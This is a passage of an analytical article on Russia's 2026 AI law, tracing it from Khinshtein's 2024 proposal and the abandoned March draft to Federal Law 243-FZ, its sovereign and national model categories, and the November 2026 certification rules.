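The law that Russia adopted in July 2026 covers only large foundation models and so far sets no penalties, so it is very different from the comprehensive, restrictive statute that Parshin is said to have opposed. But it came sooner than the government had promised, and it lets officials decide later which models many Russian organisations may use. No source connects Parshin with the drafting, so any match between the law and the view attributed to him is not evidence that he influenced it.

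### From Khinshtein's proposal to the 2025 concept

In April 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the State Duma's information policy committee, told journalists that Russia needed a separate AI law. He called the voluntary ethics declarations that companies had accepted "very good", but only two Russian laws mentioned AI and neither regulated it in substance, Interfax reported. He expected the Duma to discuss the subject as part of a Digital Code, a planned collection of rules for digital technology, but work on the AI legislation had not started.

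Khinshtein shared much of the view attributed to Parshin. He warned that a law must not "arrest technical progress", and he set no date for one. But he wanted broader rules, covering "the AI sphere in general", and did not think voluntary codes were enough. He argued that the state could regulate AI because it already regulated the internet. Parshin himself had called for binding international rules for the internet in 2021.

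The government then chose to wait. In February 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko ruled out AI legislation for two years, saying, "We do not believe that now is the time to start with regulation". According to www1.ru, the government feared that premature restrictions would slow the technology and wanted to watch other countries first. Two months earlier, however, it had sent the Duma a proposal to make developers insure their liability for harm.

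In August 2025 the Digital ministry worked with the AI Alliance, an association of large companies whose members had adopted the AI Ethics Code, to draft a concept for regulating AI until 2030. The draft listed principles such as technological sovereignty, a ban on causing harm, and not treating machines as people. It proposed no bills, according to www1.ru, so official policy still matched Parshin's advice to wait.

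### The broad draft of March 2026

The pause ended after a year, in February 2026, when Grigorenko's office announced a "flexible" framework law that would restrict AI mainly in health care, education, the courts and public safety. Most businesses would get no new duties. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026), the government acted partly to reconcile existing AI proposals, which were often fragmented or contradictory. Putin had also told the government in January to approve by 1 June a national plan for introducing AI.

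The draft law that the Digital ministry published on 18 March went well beyond that announcement. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) describes its main duties. Under the draft, AI-generated audio, video and images in advertising had to carry a label that both people and machines could read. Sellers had to tell customers when they were dealing only with AI. Services with more than 100,000 daily users in Russia had to check synthetic content for labels, and add a missing label or delete the content.

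The strictest rules applied to government information systems and critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking. Both could use only AI models from a state register of "trusted" ones. Infrastructure operators also had to log incidents and immediately disconnect any AI system that threatened to cause harm.

The draft would have required companies to notify anyone whose rights were affected by an autonomous AI decision. In cases chosen by the government, that person could also have insisted on dealing with a human. These rules would have helped a job applicant whose CV is ranked by a hiring program, but none of the duties Soloviova describes would have required the program's maker to test it for bias before selling it.

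Ilya Paschenko, a legal scholar at Kuban State University, welcomed the public discussion but found the text too vague. In *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), he objects that the draft did not clearly separate its requirements by level of risk. It also left the risk criteria, safety requirements and the procedure for checking compliance to later government acts, so a company could not predict how officials would apply the law. Stepanyan had made a similar point in 2021 about importing the EU's terms.

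In April Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, called for filters on both users' requests and models' answers. "I believe that artificial intelligence should be subject to censorship, unlike a citizen", he said, according to www1.ru's *AI in Russia to be restricted*. He reasoned that people have rights and AI does not. But a filter that blocks a question also limits what the person asking can learn. Parshin had once held the same rank in the same ministry, yet the two men took different positions on restricting AI.

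### How a narrower bill replaced the draft

Companies objected most to the requirements that models receiving special status be trained only on data of Russian origin and built only by Russian citizens. Opponents, including the oil company Rosneft, the electricity grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries, warned that such rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40 per cent and double the time needed to launch products, according to the technology news site SecurityLab.

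The opponents had an interest in high estimates, but Russian companies do depend on foreign technology. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights, or learned parameters, of Qwen, a Chinese model. T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also base their models on Qwen. A strict rule on Russian data would have disqualified all these models.

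Lawyers also criticized the draft. The presidential council that reviews civil legislation found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets thought the draft looked as though several interest groups had each written their own part.

By 22 June the government had a new text, with 13 articles instead of 21. Its title now referred to support for AI development instead of state regulation. The drafters had removed mandatory labelling, the register of trusted models, the ban on cross-border AI services and the rules on liability. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) notes that the bill did not restrict access to foreign models in general. The new version was also closer to the position of Alexander Yushchenko, first deputy chair of the Duma's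 information policy committee, who had told the radio station Govorit Moskva that month that AI legislation should be reasonable, not prohibitive.

The government sent the bill to the Duma on 25 June. It passed its first reading on 7 July, and the Duma adopted it the next day. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July. The long public consultation in the spring was on a different text, so outsiders had about two weeks to examine this one before the Duma's final vote.

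Some in the industry were unhappy with the revised bill, including Natalya Kasperskaya, a prominent software entrepreneur, who criticised it in early July. According to Business FM, the critics' main complaints were that the bill failed to protect citizens' rights, left key terms undefined and could entrench the largest companies. Others saw flaws but preferred it to the March draft.

### What the July law does

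Federal Law No. 243-FZ began to take effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to large foundation models, using the 2024 strategy's threshold of one billion parameters, and may also cover foreign models offered to users in Russia. It does not cover narrow systems, such as a website's recommendation algorithm, and would not normally cover a program that only ranks CVs. Job applicants therefore lost the notice that the March draft would have required.

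The law creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, which share several requirements. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes. The model must produce its answers and store its data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

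The Russian developer of a sovereign model must do the work at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components, even another company's model, if they come under an open licence, but its developer must still control its essential characteristics. Unnamed sources cited by SecurityLab expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. Sberbank says it trains its GigaChat model from scratch, but its engineers say the architecture is modelled on that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. So a model can apparently be sovereign even if its design borrows published foreign ideas.

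The main duties and benefits start on 1 March 2027.

| Who | What they must do | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of any large foundation model | Let users label AI-made audio and images; tell users who owns the output | No special support |
| Developers of sovereign and national models | Secure the model, set operating rules, keep technical documentation | State support, training data, a copyright exemption, possible reserved markets |
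| Social platforms with over 500,000 daily Russian users | Let users label AI-made content | No special support |
| Organisations in sectors the government selects | Use only sovereign or national models | Exemption until September 2032 for models already in use, if the data stay in Russia |

The copyright exemption could be valuable to developers of sovereign and national models. They may train these models on a protected work without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available with no technical barrier. Denuo expects them to pay nothing for this. Personal data in the same sources remain protected. A small company whose model has neither status does not get the exemption, which supports the critics' worry about entrenching large firms.

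The government's power to reserve markets could matter even more. In banking and finance, the government needs the Bank of Russia's agreement for any such requirement, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. The central bank, whose governor had warned against detailed restrictions in May, can therefore resist these requirements there.

Much of the law's effect depends on rules that the government had not written when Putin signed it. These include the procedure for granting each status, the values check, the support measures and the list of sectors where only approved models may operate. Violators will be liable, but the state has not yet set penalties, as sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) points out. In October the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the ministry was preparing six decrees. Experts had published a separate draft law on the safe use of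 AI, with duties for manufacturers and operators and rules on who is responsible for a model's mistakes. The draft, which the government has not adopted, shows that the subjects dropped in June could return.

### The rules proposed in November 2026

On 27 November the Digital ministry published draft rules for public discussion. A developer seeking either status would apply to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developer would have to disclose the model's architecture, components, training process and computing facilities, submit its own test results, and let the institute send the model unlimited queries on any subject. A government commission would then decide on the status, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026) ("A model's 'sovereignty' will cost AI developers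 almost 500 million roubles").

The values check may resemble an earlier plan that the newspaper Vedomosti described in August. Under that plan, laboratories would question a model and try to get round its safeguards, using test questions based on the values listed in a presidential decree. A developer whose model has to pass such a test would have a strong reason to build the filters that Shoitov wanted, although the law itself does not require them.

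The proposal would require each computing cluster used for a national model to have a capacity of at least one exaflop, or a quintillion calculations a second, and each cluster used for a sovereign model to have at least four. The 2024 strategy had set one exaflop as the 2030 target for the whole country, although the two figures may count different kinds of calculation. In theory, one exaflop takes about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips at the precision common in AI training, and sanctions prevent Russian companies from buying these chips legally. A start-up able to complete the paperwork could still have no realistic way to meet the computing requirements.

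The ministry estimates that compliance will cost 1,490 potentially affected developers 498 million roubles over six years, or about 334,000 roubles each. That average is misleading, because the 1,490 are owners of registered Russian software with AI features, and few of them are likely to train large foundation models. If only a handful apply, the total may be lower but the cost to each could be far higher. The estimate covers applications, corrections, access for testers and appeals, but not computing clusters. It is also separate from the figure of almost 3 billion roubles that the ministry gave in August for its wider control powers.

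In return, developers would get access to government data, except personal data and legally protected secrets. They could also request datasets not yet in the state's catalogues, according to the news agency Prime.

The rules drew immediate criticism. An expert interviewed by Business FM said bureaucratic obstacles could slow Russian models. Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, considers the requirements reasonable and expects companies to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027.

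A larger dispute is over who will have to use these models. The ministry wants to make them mandatory, with exceptions, in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. According to SecurityLab, large companies reply that free foreign models are sometimes better. Some participants in a government strategy session wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to let organisations install free models and train them further. Shadayev suggested that an organisation using a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it. This would at least provide evidence of how much quality, if any, users lose by switching to a Russian model. The government has not yet decided.

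### How much of the advice the state followed

The state only partly followed his advice on timing. Putin signed the law 17 months into Grigorenko's two-year pause. But the duties for developers start in March 2027, just after the pause would have ended, so companies get roughly the two years without new obligations that Grigorenko had promised. The abandoned March draft would have taken effect later, in September 2027. The government made it easier to legislate early by removing most of the difficult provisions.

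The law's scope fits the advice much better. Russia rejected a statute for the whole field and left hiring, lending and medical diagnosis to other laws. sl.legal describes the law as "not comprehensive". RAPSI lists the risk-based approach among the law's principles, but coverage depends on parameter count, which is a poor measure of risk. The law covers a billion-parameter model that writes birthday poems but not a smaller, specialised program that reads X-rays. The power to set special rules for sensitive sectors comes closer to a risk-based approach, although those rules would favour models for being Russian rather than for being safe.

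Under the law, developers that seek a special status must accept inspections and disclose a great deal about their models. Other developers have few new duties and can still sell to private customers. Seeking the status is formally voluntary, but it would be much less so if schools, hospitals and ministries could buy only approved models, because developers without the status would lose those customers.

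### Support for industry or state control

The government presents the law as support for industry. Its explanatory note refers to developing and introducing large models faster and making Russia technologically independent. Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Changes to the bill partly support this account. The drafters removed the provisions that companies disliked most, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta described the June changes as favouring developers, especially commercial ones.

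Kuteynikov and Popovets argue that the same law does less to manage AI's risks than to set up a system for supporting and controlling the companies that build large models. They describe a bargain in which developers get money and possibly protected markets, and in exchange accept rules on ownership, data storage and values. The main developers, Sberbank, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, would find it hard to refuse because they all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

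The two readings are compatible because the state's support gives it leverage. A developer that wants government data and public contracts has to open its model to inspection, so the state doesn't need fines to compel it. The values check is the strongest evidence for the control reading. It tests whether a chatbot's answers fit official morality, which does not make the model more capable and would not detect a biased hiring program or a wrong diagnosis. Against that reading, private users can still choose foreign models, and organisations that already use one may be able to keep it until 2032.

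Much of this arrangement could be acceptable to someone who opposed restrictive law because it would burden developers, at least for companies large enough to qualify, but less so to someone who thinks officials should not decide which AI systems people may use. The strength of that second objection depends on the government's list of compulsory sectors and exceptions. If hospitals may keep using open foreign models alongside Russian ones, the law will work mainly as a subsidy; otherwise, a developer will need the state's approval to sell to hospitals.
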